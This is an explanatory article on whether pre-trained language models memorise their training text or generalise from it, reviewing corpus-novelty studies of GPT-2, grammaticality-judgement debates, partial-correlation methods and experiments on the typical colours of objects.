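# Do pre-trained language models memorise their training text or generalise from it? Tests that compare model output with annotators and with the corpus

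## What memorising and generalising mean for a language model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text from a very large body of writing, its corpus. It can continue a story, answer a question or write an essay. Some of its output can be long passages copied word for word from the corpus. Much more matches no sentence in the corpus but may still only reflect how often its parts occurred there. Some also seems to depend on patterns that hold well beyond the training examples, such as how English forms plurals. Researchers disagree about how much output falls into each group. One way to find out is to test the model on items where corpus statistics and human judgement disagree, and see which its output matches.

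### Predictions, preferences and counts

The dispute is mostly about pre-training, the first and longest stage of a model's training. The network receives a stretch of text, without a dictionary or grammar, and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal weights so that the token that actually came next would get a slightly higher probability. This process repeats across the whole corpus. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of over 250 studies, reports corpora of roughly 5 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens for the models of the time. A related family, the masked models, predicts hidden words instead of upcoming ones.

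After pre-training, developers usually train the model further, for instance on demonstrations written by people or with reinforcement learning that rewards the answers people would probably prefer. Memorising is easier to study in a model that has only been pre-trained, because everything it learned came from one corpus, which researchers can in principle search.

The same next-token predictions also show what a model favours without making it write anything. To get the probability of a whole string, multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the tokens before it:

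P(the boy eats) = P(the) × P(boy | the) × P(eats | the boy)

The product of many token probabilities quickly shrinks towards zero, so researchers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum called the string's log-probability. "The boy eats" and "the boy eat" have the same first two terms, which cancel when one sum is subtracted from the other. If the model gives "eats" a probability of 0.02 and "eat" 0.001, the log-probabilities differ by ln 20, or about 3. Researchers who write that a model "prefers" one form mean only that it gives that form a higher log-probability. Chang and Bergen report that models consistently give the grammatical member of such pairs the higher probability. Strings of unequal length need more care, because every extra token can only lower the total.

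The simplest corpus statistics are n-gram counts. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, so "the dog barked" is a 3-gram. If it occurs 300 times in a corpus where "the dog" occurs 60,000 times, a predictor based only on counts would give "barked" a probability of 300/60,000, or 0.005, after "the dog". Such a predictor is a useful baseline because it reflects only what occurred in the corpus, but it handles unseen strings poorly because their count is zero. One remedy, the ∞-gram model, uses the longest run of preceding words that appears somewhere in the corpus and counts what followed it there. Many developers keep their corpora private, so researchers have to count in another collection, such as Google Books, and hope that the frequencies in this corpus proxy are close enough to those in the original.

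### Four notions under two words

The most familiar sense of memorising is verbatim memorisation, in which a model reproduces a specific string from its training text. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), a study of models that write computer code, gives this as one prominent definition in the literature. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes work on a less clear-cut case, in which models piece together a passage from several near-duplicates in the corpus rather than from a single document.

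A high probability doesn't prove that a string was memorised, either. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) makes the point with Bayes' rule. Write p for the prompt and s for the continuation:

P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p)

The left side can be large because the prompt and the continuation are specifically associated, as a line of a poem is with the next line, or just because P(s) is large. "And so on" is a likely continuation of many sentences, so producing it does not show that a model has memorised any document. A stricter test, counterfactual memorisation, measures how much a model's performance on a sequence changes between training with that sequence and training without it. This takes a great deal of compute at the scale of a modern corpus.

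Distributional memorisation is a looser notion, in which the model's probabilities follow how often things occurred in the training text, whether or not it ever repeats a passage. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, define it as a correlation. They compute log-probabilities for phrases from corpus counts and measure how well the resulting ranking agrees with the ranking from the model's own log-probabilities. They define distributional generalisation as the opposite, so a weaker correlation counts as more generalisation. This definition is convenient but debatable. A model that had learned a rule perfectly would still rank common words above rare ones, because common words are more likely to come next. A badly trained model whose guesses were half noise would also have a low correlation without generalising.

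The other two notions, analogy and rule, describe how a model handles new items. A model works by analogy if it treats a new item like the stored examples most similar to it. It works by rule if it applies a general statement equally to every member of a class, however rare the word.

An invented example shows how the four differ. Suppose the corpus gives the past tense of *cling* as *clung* 9,900 times and mistakenly as *clinged* 100 times. Suppose also that it contains neither the made-up verb *dwing* nor any past tense of it.

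| | Past tense of *cling* | Past tense of *dwing* |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memorisation | *clung*, where a stored sentence continues that way | nothing to reproduce |
| Distributional memorisation | *clung* over *clinged*, by 99 to 1 | no preference |
| Analogy | *clung*, since the closest stored example is the verb itself | *dwung*, after *clung*, *stung* and *flung* |
| Rule (add *-ed*) | *clinged*, unless a stored exception blocks it | *dwinged* |

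The familiar verb is almost useless as evidence, because three of the four notions give *clung* directly and a rule with a list of exceptions gives it too. A regular verb like *walk* would be even less useful, since all four give *walked*. *Dwing* separates analogy from rule only because the verbs it resembles are irregular. Both analogy and rule would add *-ed* to a made-up verb that rhymed with *walk* and *talk*.

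The blank for distributional memorisation in the right-hand column also depends on what one counts. There are no whole-word counts for *dwing*, but models work with pieces of words, and a corpus has plenty of statistics on those, such as how often *-ed* or *-ung* ends a verb and how often *-ung* follows a cluster of consonants. Stored frequencies of these pieces can favour one form over another even for a word that never occurred, so distributional memorisation overlaps with analogy. A lot of the disagreement comes from this overlap. When a model handles new words, one person may call it generalisation and another may say the model is still relying on remembered examples. Both can be right, because analogy is a way of generalising that depends on stored items.

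### From the past tense to GPT-2

The debate over memorising and generalising is older than language models. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small neural network to turn English verb stems into past tenses. The network had no rule for *-ed* and no list of exceptions. It used the same connection weights for regular and irregular verbs, and still gave plausible past tenses for many verbs outside its training set. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long critique in 1988, which led to the view that regular past tenses come from a rule and irregular ones from a memory for words. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the issue as whether rules and memory for words need separate mechanisms or can emerge from a single distributed system.

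Classical learning theory treated memorisation as fitting noise and failing to find the structure. That view doesn't suit the English past tense, where a speaker has to memorise *went* as the past tense of *go* but needs a rule to handle new verbs. *The Rules-and-Facts Model* argues that many realistic tasks also need both abilities. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) goes further and treats memorisation as the basis from which generalisation develops, though it concedes that nobody yet has a good account of what these models store.

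Large language models revived the suspicion of copying, which was now expressed more bluntly. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called the models "stochastic parrots". Later writers took this to mean that the models memorise what they have seen and recombine it in shallow ways. At the time, few people had systematically compared generated text with the training text.

In *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the text generated by four models was new. Three of the models were trained on the same 103 million words of Wikipedia. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), was trained on 7.7 billion words of web text. Each model continued 1,000 prompts from held-out text, and the researchers searched the output for n-grams that appeared neither in the training text nor earlier in the same passage. For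 comparison, they ran the same search on the human-written text that followed each prompt.

Short word sequences were less often new in the models' text than in human text. In text from the Wikipedia models, 2% to 3% of two-word sequences and 17% to 22% of three-word sequences were new, compared with 6% and 31% in the human text. For sequences longer than six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text. The lower novelty of the short sequences was partly due to the sampling method, which chose from only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. When the researchers sampled from the full distribution, the models' text was more novel than the human text at every length, but the quality of the writing fell.

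GPT-2 sometimes reproduced training passages of more than 1,000 words. The 100-word passages it copied appeared in the training text more than ten times on average, whereas a randomly chosen passage of that length typically appears once. Repetition in the corpus therefore probably explains much of the copying.

New strings alone are weak evidence of abstraction. Randomly sampling from a table of three-word counts would also produce ten-word sequences that nobody had ever written, and most would be nonsense. McCoy and colleagues therefore check whether the text is both new and well formed. They parsed the sentences and removed the words, and found that 67% of GPT-2's sentences had a structure that no training sentence had, compared with 65% of the human sentences. They also manually checked the words GPT-2 had coined, such as *IKEA-ness* and *Brazilianisms*. About 96% were well formed, compared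 with 99% of the new words in the human text. GPT-2 chose correctly between *-s* and *-es* in 72 of 74 new plurals (*SQLes* was one of the errors), and made the verb agree with a new plural noun in 25 of 26 cases. It also wrote "the 752th year", which looks like a regular ending applied where English has an exception.

These results don't settle whether GPT-2 was using rules or analogies. It could have formed a new word like *elephants* by adding *-s* to *elephant*, or by replacing *giraffe* with *elephant* in *giraffes*. McCoy and colleagues say they can't be certain about any one word, so they rely on a few unusual cases. GPT-2 produced *LHAWs* from *LHAW*, a stem that appeared in the prompt but nowhere in the training text. The model therefore had little basis for comparing it with other words, and more likely just added an ending. In another passage, the prompt contained *torero*, a bullfighter,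 and GPT-2 went on to write *tearro*, *tornro* and *tearingros*. English has no ending *-ro* that attaches to verbs. It looks as if forms of *tear* had replaced the first four letters of *torero*, which would be an unusual kind of analogy. The researchers suspect that GPT-2 uses both rules and analogies, but they have too few examples to draw a firmer conclusion.

Their search also found the mistaken regular form of all 92 basic irregular verbs of English in GPT-2's training text. This undermined an old assumption, common in studies of child language, that learners never hear forms like *teached* or *becomed*, so a child who says one must have made it up. Researchers would need to search the training text even for *dwing* before assuming it was absent.

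### Where the question stands in 2026

The claim that everything a language model produces is recalled text is no longer tenable. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. The conjecture is, roughly, that waves can't stay extremely focused for long. According to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), the proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. The models produced it on October 18, and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, followed the next day. Mathematicians had previously proved only special cases, including local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and Kakeya in three in 2025, so no corpus can have contained the general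 proof.

Of the four notions, verbatim memorisation and matching the frequencies of strings can't fully explain how a model proves a new theorem. Analogy still could, since mathematicians themselves often find proofs by adapting a technique from a similar problem. The prose may also be copied even when the theorem is new. The complaint *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* points to a passage in an OpenAI mathematics paper that closely resembles part of an uncited paper from a decade earlier, and argues that the model must have trained on the earlier paper. This is a reasonable inference, but it can't be confirmed without access to the training data. GPT-2 had already produced both copied passages and new constructions on a small scale.

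The mathematics results also provide little evidence about pre-training by itself, because reasoning models get a great deal of training after it and work at length before they answer. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied an earlier batch of results on October 6, reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The next day, in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2026) objected that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the system's training, post-training or data augmentation. He wrote that the ability might be general, or might come from synthetic data in a field where a computer can check the answers. One earlier result is some evidence that the ability is general. OpenAI attributes its solution of the unit distance problem, an open question in geometry, to a general-purpose reasoning model and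 not to a system trained specifically for mathematics. But "general-purpose" describes what a model is for, so it is still unclear how much of the ability comes from next-word prediction and how much from everything that came later.

A proof in harmonic analysis can't show how a pre-trained model arrives at the past tense of *dwing*. The same model might store *clung* as a single item, form most new plurals by something close to a rule, and handle odd verbs by their resemblance to known ones. The open question is which behaviours depend on stored items, and what mechanism lets the model generalise in the others.

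## How comparing a model with annotators and with its corpus is meant to separate the two

The argument for testing a model on items where people and the corpus disagree runs as follows:

1. If a model only reproduces the statistics of its training text, its preferences will follow those statistics on every item.
2. On some items, the statistics favour one answer and annotators favour another.
3. On those items, the model's preferences follow the annotators.
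4. So the model does not only reproduce the statistics of its training text. It has abstracted a pattern that holds beyond them.

After "The keys to the cabinet", nearly every English speaker would choose *are* over *is*, because the subject is *keys*. Suppose a corpus contains "cabinet is" 900 times and "cabinet are" 30 times. Two-word counts would favour *is*, so if a model gives *are* the higher probability, those counts can't explain why.

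A different count might explain the model's choice of *are*. Sentences that start with "The keys" probably continue with *are* much more often than with *is*, whatever comes in between, so a table that paired the first noun of a sentence with the next verb would also give *are*. A corpus has any number of such statistics, and the premises rule out only those that somebody has counted. Concluding that the model has learned an abstraction also requires a reason to think that no other simple count would give the same result.

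### What each result would support

If a model matches both the annotators and the corpus, the result is nearly useless for telling memorisation from generalisation. *Do we need neural models to explain human judgments of acceptability?* compared several models with native speakers' ratings of sentences from essays by learners of English. The predictions of neural models correlated with the ratings at 0.527, and those of a 4-gram model at 0.528. A good match with people on that material is therefore no evidence that a model does more than count short word sequences.

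The argument for generalisation holds only if the model's choices match the annotators' and differ from what the corpus statistic predicts. That result would rule out the statistic as the source of the choices, and a large, varied set of test items would make it harder to find another statistic that fits. Even then, the test would not show whether the model works by rule or by analogy. A model could choose *are* after "The keys to the cabinet" because the phrase resembles stored examples such as "The doors to the house are".

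When a model follows the corpus against the annotators, this can fairly be read as distributional memorisation only if both were tested on the same question, and often they weren't. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, point out that a good model should give "He went to the store" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store", because people write the first more often. An annotator judging grammar would rate the two equally. The model's probabilities would correctly reflect the text, and it could still have learned the grammar perfectly well. Rathkopf and Millière, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, also warn against dismissing a model's strategy as incompetent just because people use a different one.

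When a model's output matches neither the annotators nor the corpus, researchers should first check whether the test was fair. *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Lampinen, 2024) re-examined a finding that models were worse than people at making verbs agree in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, 40 practice trials and feedback after every answer, while the models had received none of these. When Lampinen put two simpler example sentences before each question, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, made fewer errors than the people in every condition. He also searched its training text and found none of the test sentences. The original gap between models and people was therefore poor evidence about what such models had learned.

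### Measuring the match

Real results rarely fit neatly into one of these four groups, because models usually match both the annotators and the corpus to some extent. Researchers therefore start with three correlations across the test items: model with annotators (r_MA), model with corpus (r_MC) and annotators with corpus (r_AC). They need the third because a model that follows the corpus will also match the annotators wherever the corpus and annotators agree.

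Annotators also disagree with each other, so even an excellent model won't match them perfectly. The agreement ceiling estimates how closely a model could match them. In *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025) randomly split people's ratings of 1,450 sentences into two groups and found that the groups correlated at 0.860. A model that correlated with such ratings at 0.8 would match them nearly as well as another group of people would.

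Suppose a study finds correlations of 0.8 between model and annotators, 0.6 between model and corpus, and 0.5 between annotators and corpus. Some of the 0.8 may arise only because both the model and the annotators follow the corpus. A partial correlation removes that part:

r_MA·C = (r_MA − r_MC × r_AC) / √((1 − r_MC²) × (1 − r_AC²))

The product in the numerator is the correlation one would expect if the corpus were the only link between the model and the annotators. The denominator rescales the remainder, because the corpus has already accounted for some of the variation in each. With the invented numbers:

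r_MA·C = (0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5) / √(0.64 × 0.75) = 0.5 / 0.693 ≈ 0.72

Swapping the roles of the annotators and the corpus gives the match with the corpus once the annotators are held constant:

r_MC·A = (0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5) / √(0.36 × 0.75) = 0.2 / 0.520 ≈ 0.38

The model's match with people is mostly independent of the counts. But 0.38 is well above zero, so the model also follows the corpus in ways that people don't. These findings are compatible, and a paper that reports only the larger number omits one of them.

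A regression with both predictors gives a similar result. With all three measures on a common scale, the model's preferences are best predicted by giving the annotators a weight of 0.67 and the corpus a weight of 0.27. Adding the corpus to the annotators raises the variance explained from 64% to 69%, while adding the annotators to the corpus raises it from 36% to 69%.

Some researchers reverse the regression and predict the human ratings. Tjuatja and colleagues predicted them from a sentence's log-probability under the model, the frequency of its individual words, and its length. They found that rare words lowered the models' probabilities more than they lowered people's ratings, so a fair comparison required correcting the models' scores for word frequency. Larger models needed less correction, apparently because they were better at predicting rare words from context.

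These comparisons help little if the annotators and the corpus nearly always agree. For example, if they correlate at 0.9, and the model correlates with the annotators at 0.8 and with the corpus at 0.78, the model's partial correlations are 0.36 with the annotators and 0.23 with the corpus. If the model's correlation with the corpus were 0.82 instead of 0.78, the partial correlations would be 0.25 and 0.38, so the corpus would have the higher one. A change that small could easily come from a different sample of sentences, or from error in a corpus proxy.

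### Choosing items where the predictions diverge

The remedy is to choose test items on which the competing explanations predict different answers. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, show how much this choice matters. They asked 100 native English speakers which of two eight-word sentences they were more likely to hear or read, and compared the answers with the preferences of nine models. Seven were neural networks, including GPT-2. The other two were tables of 2-gram and 3-gram counts, roughly equivalent to a model that has memorised only short word sequences.

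In their preprint, Golan and colleagues first tested nine language models on 90 random pairs of sentences from Reddit. On average, any two models preferred the same sentence in 84.5% of the pairs. All nine predicted people's choices better than chance, and none fell significantly below the agreement ceiling, which the researchers estimated by predicting each person's choices from the majority vote of the nine others who saw the same pairs. The models did not differ significantly from one another, so this test did not show GPT-2 to be closer to people than a table of two-word counts.

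The researchers then searched the Reddit sentences for pairs on which two models strongly disagreed. They chose ten for each of the 36 pairings of models, or 360 in all. The models now differed clearly in how well they matched people. GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a masked model, did best, and the 2-gram table did worst. Six of the nine models, including both tables, fell significantly below the ceiling. When the researchers replaced words in real sentences to make the models disagree even more, both tables' agreement with people dropped far below 50%, so people usually preferred the sentence that the table ranked lower.

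The two models in a pairing always disagree, so every human choice counts for one and against the other, and the nine models' scores must average 50%. The scores can rank the models, but they don't show how often a model agrees with people about ordinary text. The tables are only a proxy for GPT-2's own corpus, because the models weren't all trained on the same text.

A further test went against GPT-2. The researchers altered real sentences so that one model gave them at least as high a probability as the originals while another model gave them a lower one. GPT-2 gave "We either wish for it or ourselves do" a slightly higher log-probability than "I always cover for him and make excuses" (−36.15 against −36.46). All ten people who saw the pair chose the second sentence, and the 2-gram table also gave it the higher probability. A determined search can find items on which even a good model predicts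 people's choices less well than simple counts do, so the way researchers choose items affects the result. Golan and colleagues chose theirs before they had any human answers. In a test of whether annotators or the corpus better match a model's output, the equivalent precaution is to choose the items without looking at that output.

### The objection that agreement is frequency in disguise

People mostly write acceptable sentences, so acceptable sentences are also the common ones. A model that prefers them may seem to have learned the grammar when it has only learned what is common. This objection came up in a dispute that began when Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models whether sentences were grammatically correct. The models did much worse than people and tended to answer yes regardless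 of the sentence.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct also tests whether it knows what "grammatically correct" means. They paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. The models scored at or near 100% on every construction except deeply nested clauses, on which people were right only 47.1% of the time. The size of the models' preference also predicted how many people accepted a sentence, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.67 for the two models tested. Hu and colleagues concluded that the models generalise about grammar much as people do.

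Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that comparing the probabilities of paired sentences held models to a different standard from people, who can judge a sentence on its own. If probability measures grammaticality, some cut-off should separate the good sentences from the bad, but the best one they could find was right only 60% of the time for one model and 58% for the other. They also suggested that the models may assign higher probabilities to well-formed sentences simply because the web contains more of them. GPT-4 outscored people in a later test, but the test sentences were online by then, so exposure to them in training may explain its score.

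In their 2025 paper, Hu and colleagues explain why a cut-off should fail even for a model that knows the grammar. They assume that a writer has a message m in mind and usually puts it into words correctly (g = 1), but sometimes makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s adds up all the ways it could have come about:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Let ε be the small chance of an error, K the number of different errors a writer could make at that point, and P(m) the probability of the message. The correct sentence has a probability of about (1 − ε) × P(m). A version with one particular error has a probability of about (ε / K) × (1 − ε) × P(m). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(m) and leaves K/ε. If ε is 0.01 and K is 10, the correct sentence is 1,000 times more probable than the version with the error, however odd the message.

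When two sentences are unrelated, the probabilities of their messages don't cancel out. Suppose an error makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable. If the ungrammatical sentence expresses a message that is 10,000 times more common, it will still be ten times more probable than the grammatical one. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about more than one moon.

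The researchers tested the account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In matched English pairs, the models preferred the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time. When they pooled the sentences and compared grammatical with ungrammatical ones at random, even the best scoring method ranked the grammatical one higher no more than 75% of the time. The five-point difference is in the predicted direction but is not large.

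This is a good answer to the demand for a cut-off, but it doesn't rule out the frequency explanation. The small ε in the formula means that errors are rare in text, and a model could prefer correct sentences because it has learned this. It would still have to recognise errors in sentences it had never seen, which takes some generalisation, but perhaps only a shallow kind, such as pairing the first noun with the next verb. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* that a preference for the right sentence may come from a flawed approximation of the rule. They also call the test extremely lenient, because a model passes however small its preference is.

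Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tried to separate grammar from probability inside the network. A model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. They averaged the points for grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and took the direction from one average to the other. They then classified new sentences by how far they lay along that direction. To test whether the direction only tracked probability, they recalculated it from grammatical sentences to which the model gave very low probability and ungrammatical ones to which it gave very high probability. If the direction had only tracked probability, this should have made it useless for classifying sentences. Across 25 models, the largest average loss of accuracy was 3.19 percentage points.

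That is strong evidence that these models represent something about grammar separately from probability, though the smallest models did so much less reliably. It doesn't show that they use this information when they generate text. The experiment also used each model's own probabilities rather than counts from its corpus, so some corpus statistic could still be the source of the distinction.

### The objection that people memorise too

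Annotators' judgements are influenced by frequency, although the comparison treats them as a standard independent of it. *Word and construction probabilities explain the acceptability of certain long-distance dependency structures* (Poliak, Chen and Gibson, 2025) examines questions such as "What did Mary say that John bought?" Many people find the same question worse with *murmur* in place of *say*, and linguists have often attributed this to a hidden difference in grammatical structure. Poliak and colleagues used a large corpus of American English to calculate how common each of 48 verbs is and how often it takes a clause with *that*. They conclude that people accept these questions more readily when the words and constructions in them are more probable. They got similar results when they repeated the experiment and when they tested adjectives such as *glad*.

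A model and a group of annotators might agree because both have picked up the same frequencies from the same language. This is unlikely in the keys example, since people choose *are* even though the most obvious frequency count points against it. It is a more serious worry when the judgement is a matter of degree. The wording of the question also matters. Golan and colleagues asked people which sentence they were more likely to come across, which is close to asking them to estimate frequency. A model that matches those answers may just be good at estimating frequency, so the match is little evidence of whether it has a rule.

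The best reply is that frequency explains only part of how people judge sentences. White and Rawlins (2020), in *Frequency, acceptability, and selection*, collected acceptability ratings for 1,000 English verbs in 50 sentence patterns. They filled the patterns with words like *someone* and *something* so that implausible content wouldn't affect the ratings. They then tried to predict the ratings from how often each verb occurred in each pattern in a corpus, and their best method explained less than a third of the variance. Unreliable counts for rare verbs don't seem to be the reason, because the predictions were no worse for rare verbs than for common ones.

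Their explanation is that speakers work out much of what a verb allows from its meaning and the other patterns it occurs in, so they needn't have heard every acceptable combination. Poliak and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that people follow frequency. Both are right, because frequency does predict human judgements, but only weakly. A match between model and annotators is informative on the large part of human judgement that the counts don't predict.

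White and Rawlins also found that BERT, a masked language model, predicted the ratings far better than any of the methods based on counts of verbs and patterns. BERT learned only from text, so the text must contain much of the information that people's judgements reflect, in a form that those counts don't capture. That information could be a general pattern or a more complicated set of stored frequencies, and a correlation with annotators doesn't distinguish between these. One way to find out is to remove the relevant sentences from the corpus, retrain the model and check whether its predictions still match the ratings.

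## The typical colours of objects

Most bananas are yellow, but *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) found "green banana" 332% more often than "yellow banana" in Google Books. Writers can leave out a banana's usual colour because readers will assume it, but they need the adjective to describe an unripe one. The philosopher Paul Grice wrote in 1975 that speakers give as much information as the situation requires, and no more. As a result, text over-represents the unusual and under-represents the obvious, which researchers call reporting bias.

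Colour is therefore useful for comparing models with people and corpora, because it provides items on which annotators and the corpus disagree for a known reason. A model that only reproduced counts of neighbouring words would call bananas green. There is also less reason to worry that annotators follow word frequencies here, because people know the colour of a banana from seeing bananas.

### Human ratings for 521 objects

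Paik and colleagues built the Color Dataset, or CoDa, to record the colours people associate with common objects. They took objects from a collection of images and dropped those that appeared fewer than 25 times in Wikipedia. They also removed words for people, transparent things and broad categories such as food, which left 521 objects. Paid online workers saw the name of each object and rated from 1 to 5 how often it comes in each of 11 basic colours. The researchers rescaled each worker's ratings to add up to 1, then averaged them across workers. For carrots, the averages were 0.797 for orange and 0.023 for brown.

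A clustering algorithm then sorted the objects into three groups by how widely their ratings were spread. The single-colour group has 198 objects, such as carrots and spinach. The multi-colour group has 208 objects, such as apples, that each have two to four typical colours. The any-colour group has 115 objects, such as shirts and cars.

If reporting bias works as described, writers should mention colour least often for single-colour objects. Google Books fits this prediction. A colour word came just before the object's name in about 6% of occurrences for single-colour objects, 10% for multi-colour objects and 20% for any-colour objects.

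The same counts give the corpus's own estimate of an object's colours:

share of colour c for object o = count(c before o) / count(any of the 11 colours before o)

The colour with the largest share of the corpus counts matched the annotators' top colour for 36.3% of all objects and 43.9% of single-colour objects. The counts therefore disagree with the annotators on most objects, including bananas. Only the objects on which they disagree can show whether a model follows the counts or the annotators.

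### Small models followed the text

Paik and colleagues tested 14 text-only models, which were versions of GPT-2 or of the masked models RoBERTa and ALBERT. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The researchers gave each model sentences such as "Most bananas are ___" and compared the probabilities it assigned to the 11 colours. On average, the models' rankings correlated at about 63 with the Google Books counts and at only 40 to 43 with the annotators. (Correlations on CoDa are multiplied by 100, as in the papers.) The gap was about the same in all three groups of objects. The researchers tried several wordings and kept the best result for each object, which should have helped the models match the annotators.

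Google Books was not the training text of these models, but a poor proxy is much more likely to weaken a correlation than to create one. So it is fair to conclude that the models' output followed text statistics more than human judgement. Paik and colleagues went further and argued that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can learn about colour.

One of their own experiments gives some reason to doubt this. They trained a small classifier to predict colours from the models' internal representations of 311 objects and tested it on objects it had not seen. With RoBERTa's representations, the average correlation with annotators was 54.9. The classifier may have learned general facts about colour from its 311 examples, but the representations probably held more information than RoBERTa's answers showed. The correlation was higher, at 63.9, with representations from CLIP, a model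 trained on images and their captions.

### Larger models moved towards the annotators

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with much larger text-only models from three families, T5, GPT-3 and PaLM. The largest model had 540 billion parameters. They used the prompt "It is known that most bananas have the color", replacing "bananas" with each object in turn, and recorded the log-probability of each of the 11 colours as the next word. In some runs they put one or five worked examples before the prompt.

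Given five examples, PaLM-540B named the annotators' top colour for 64.9% of the objects and the largest GPT-3 model for 63.1%, compared with 36.3% for the n-gram counts. On the single-colour objects, PaLM reached 80.8% and GPT-3 82.3%, compared with 43.9% for the counts. The difference between 64.9% and 36.3% is 149 objects, so PaLM matched the annotators' top colour on at least 149 objects where the counts did not, as the argument for abstraction requires.

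Many of the remaining errors are debatable. Liu and colleagues looked at ten of PaLM's errors on single-colour objects and found only one that was clearly wrong, the answer that picnic baskets are red. In the other nine, PaLM's answers included yellow for mangoes, which the annotators had rated orange, and black for scorpions, which they had rated brown.

Liu and colleagues also measured how well each model's ranking of all 11 colours matched the annotators' ranking and the n-gram ranking. The GPT-3 sizes are third-party estimates because OpenAI did not disclose them.

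| Model | Parameters | No examples: annotators | No examples: n-grams | Five examples: annotators | Five examples: n-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 20.3 | 48.8 | 25.4 | 42.2 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 27.8 | 58.0 | 37.1 | 51.9 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 41.0 | 63.5 | 47.1 | 57.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 52.8 | 65.0 | 62.3 | 55.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 34.7 | 61.5 | 52.6 | 62.0 |
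| PaLM | 62 billion | 33.5 | 64.4 | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 46.0 | 66.3 | 66.2 | 60.1 |

With five examples, larger models match annotators much more closely, and the largest match annotators more closely than they match n-grams. Liu and colleagues concluded that very large models start to overcome reporting bias and can abstract physical common sense from text.

The correlation with n-grams hardly falls, though. In PaLM it goes from 62.0 to 60.1 as the model grows almost seventyfold. The annotators' own ranking correlates with the n-grams at 44.2, so a model that ranked colours exactly as they do would score about 16 points lower than PaLM-540B. The published correlations give PaLM-540B a partial correlation of about 0.55 with the annotators when the n-gram counts are held constant, and about 0.46 with the counts when the annotators' ranking is held constant. These values are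 rough, because the published correlations are averages over objects, but they suggest that PaLM's ranking follows both the annotators and the counts.

Without examples, the partial correlations are about 0.25 with the annotators and 0.58 with the counts. The pattern that Paik and colleagues found in small models therefore also appears in a model with 540 billion parameters. In both families, the match with n-grams increases with each increase in model size.

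PaLM's accuracy without examples also rises with size, from 29.6% to 42.6%. This is possible because accuracy depends only on the colour ranked first, whereas the correlation covers all 11, including whether a carrot is more likely to be blue or pink, which few people have a view on. A model with no other information may rank the more common colour words higher, which would bring its ranking closer to the counts.

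### What the examples and the wording change

The five examples were random objects from CoDa, each with the annotators' top colour. PaLM can't have learned the colours of the other 516 objects from these examples, so the information must already have been in the model.

The examples may make it clear that the typical colour is wanted, whereas without them the model only has to continue a sentence plausibly. Lampinen's two practice sentences had a similar effect on the grammar test. If so, the scores with examples are the better measure of what PaLM had learned, and those without examples show what it does by default.

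But the examples might also make the model's predictions resemble a particular kind of text, such as picture books and vocabulary lessons, in which typical colours appear more often. PaLM's predictions would then still reflect its corpus, but a different part of it. The experiment can't separate these explanations. However, all three T5 models were less accurate with five examples than with none.

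The wording of the prompt matters almost as much. With no examples, the largest GPT-3 model scored 55.5% with the original prompt and 62.2% with one that began "It is common sense that the color of most". RoBERTa was far more sensitive to wording. Its accuracy was 37.6% when Paik and colleagues chose the best of ten wordings for each object, but 7.3% with the single prompt that Liu and colleagues used, slightly below the 9.1% expected from guessing.

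The prompt contains the word "most", so a model could get the colour right by learning which colours occur in sentences with that word. Writers often mention green bananas but would rarely write that most bananas are green. Liu and colleagues raised this objection themselves and tested GPT-3 with other quantifiers. Removing "most" lowered its accuracy to 46.3%, still ten points above the n-gram baseline. The word therefore helps but can't fully explain GPT-3's accuracy, although the prompt still contained "It is known that", which also suggests a general truth.

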